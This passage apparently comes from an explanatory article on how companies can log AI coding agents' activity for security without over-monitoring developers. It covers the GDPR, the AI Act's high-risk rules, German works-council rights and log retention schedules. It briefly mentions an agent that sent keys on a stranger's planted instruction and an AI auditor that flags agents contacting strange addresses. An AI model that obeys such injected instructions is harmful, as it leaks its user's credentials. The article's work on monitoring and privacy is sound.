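The agent works under Ines's account, so its logs also record her activity. Her security team has good reason to keep her name in them, because without it an analyst can't quickly find the laptop or the keys to revoke. Her request also helps explain the agent's actions, and Elastic lacked that kind of record when it investigated the Mac with the open tunnel. A full record could also clear Ines by showing that the instruction to send the keys came from a stranger.

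Ines can reply that her prompts reveal much more than her finished code does. They show when she works, what she doesn't understand and how often she has to ask again, and they may include remarks about her health or her manager. The company could use records it collected to detect data theft in her next appraisal. If developers expect that, some may move to personal accounts, where the company has fewer records of what the agent or an attacker does.

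The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, accepts the security argument but limits what follows from it. Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which can be a legal basis for processing personal data under Article 6(1)(f). Consent is a poor basis at work, because an employee can't easily refuse. Article 5 then sets three limits that matter here:

- Purpose: the company can't collect logs for security and then use them for an incompatible purpose, such as ranking developers.
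- Minimisation: it may collect only what the purpose requires. If a command and a file path are enough to detect a theft, the company needs a further reason to record every prompt.
- Storage: it may keep data that identifies Ines only as long as the purpose requires.

Article 13 entitles Ines to know in advance what the company records and why. Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data, which could include her transcripts. Systematic monitoring of employees usually also requires an impact assessment under Article 35, in which the company has to consider less intrusive options.

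Regulators have applied these limits to ordinary workplace software. In December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000, partly because software on employees' computers took regular screenshots and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle. The CNIL objected that people also work away from the keyboard. The same objection applies to developers who use coding agents, since they may read or think for ten minutes while the agent works.

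### Watching the agent or watching the developer

The same data can serve either purpose, and vendors' dashboards show how easily a company could move from one to the other. OpenAI's *Governance and Observability* describes a Codex analytics dashboard with a table that ranks users by measures such as credits, tokens and their current streak of use. Administrators can also export each person's daily activity, with email addresses where the company allows it. OpenAI leaves out lines of code and performance scores, saying that lines of code are a noisy measure that can reward the wrong behaviour. Token counts are no better a measure of someone's work, since an agent stuck on a failing test uses many tokens.

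A company that only wants to know what Codex costs can request totals for the whole workspace, without per-user rows. People investigating a security alert need to identify the session and eventually the person, but they don't need a ranking of developers.

Under the AI Act, this difference could decide whether the monitoring system itself is high-risk. Point 4(b) of Annex III, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples on both sides of the line:

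| Commission's example | High-risk? | Closest use of agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores lawyers on billing hours and response times, then allocates work by the score | Yes | AI scores developers on their use of the agent, and managers give out projects accordingly |
| AI tracks parcels and tells the employee in charge when one leaves its route | No, because any monitoring of the worker is incidental | LLM auditor finds that an agent contacted a strange address |
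| AI collects attendance records into a report without judging anyone | No, under an exemption for preparatory tasks | AI compiles a list of sessions for an investigator |

The parcel example supports treating a security auditor as low-risk, but the two cases differ in who is alerted. The parcel warning goes only to the employee responsible for the parcel, while an alert about Ines's agent goes to a team that could report her.

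The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) says AI used solely for cybersecurity, including AI that identifies stolen data, is not a safety component of critical infrastructure. That exclusion applies only to the critical infrastructure category, so it doesn't exempt a security tool that also evaluates employees. A system that builds a baseline for each developer and flags unusual people is therefore a harder case than one that flags unusual agent actions. It may also count as profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* explains that a system listed in Annex III can't use the exemption for minor tasks if it profiles people.

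If the monitoring AI is high-risk, the company will have to keep that AI's logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. A repository baseline avoids much of this risk because it describes a project instead of a person.

### What a works council can demand

In Germany the company may also need its works council's agreement before it turns the export on. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that a system is covered if it is capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An export that records a developer's email address and the time of every command meets that test.

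A January 2024 ruling from the Hamburg Labour Court shows a limit to the right. A works council tried to stop an employer from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer had no access to the records and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone. A company that collects coding-agent logs centrally does have access and could use the logs to monitor its developers.

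A useful agreement would name the permitted purposes, forbid using the logs in appraisals, and state who may connect a session to a person. For example, the collector could replace Ines's email address with a code. Analysts would work with the code. After an alert, two people, one of them from the works council, could approve looking up the name. The GDPR still treats the coded records as personal data. At night, the second approval could come too late to stop a theft, so the agreement should let an analyst look up the name at once in an emergency and have the works council check the reason the next day.

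### Reconciling the duty to keep with the duty to delete

The longest period in the first table is PCI DSS's 12 months, but the GDPR requires the company to delete Ines's data as soon as it no longer needs it. PCI DSS is a contractual requirement, so it isn't the kind of legal obligation that overrides a deletion request under Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR. The company therefore has to show that keeping the records for a year serves a legitimate interest and that a shorter period wouldn't be enough.

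Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls this period a legal baseline for retention schedules, but a company can't use that baseline for an ordinary coding agent because the article doesn't apply to one.

A security purpose doesn't justify keeping logs for an arbitrary period. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000 over its handling of staff data, which included keeping email metadata for 90 days and web browsing logs for 12 months. The decision concerned one public employer under Italian employment rules, so it doesn't make keeping such logs for a year unlawful everywhere. But a log of the addresses a developer's agent contacted is similar enough to a browsing log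 that a company should be able to justify how long it keeps one.

Much of the conflict disappears if the company stops treating the log as one thing. The records that auditors need for longest mostly aren't the ones that reveal most about Ines. A schedule for her company might look like this:

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and usage totals for each team | Two years | Budgeting needs no names |
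| Events from systems within PCI DSS, with commands and paths but a code instead of the name | 12 months, the latest three ready to search | The card industry's minimum |
| The same events from other systems | Six months | Covers thefts that come to light late |
| The list that connects codes to names | As long as the events it belongs to | Deleting it earlier would make an investigation much harder |
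| Prompts and tool output | 60 days, for investigators only | Covers a stolen key that someone reports after six weeks |
| Transcripts on laptops | 30 days or less | The central copy makes a longer period unnecessary |
| Everything about a confirmed incident | Until the investigation and any legal claims end | GDPR Article 17(3)(e) allows this |

Only the PCI DSS retention period is a fixed minimum. The others are judgements, and the company should record them with its reasons. If it discovers most thefts within two weeks, keeping prompts for 60 days is hard to justify.

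The last row needs its own procedure. Once the payment service reports the stolen key, someone has to suspend deletion for Ines's session before the 60 days run out. The suspension should cover only that session, because extending it to every developer would keep hundreds of people's prompts over one theft. The company should also check its backups, since a prompt that the SIEM deleted on day 60 may stay in a backup for another year.
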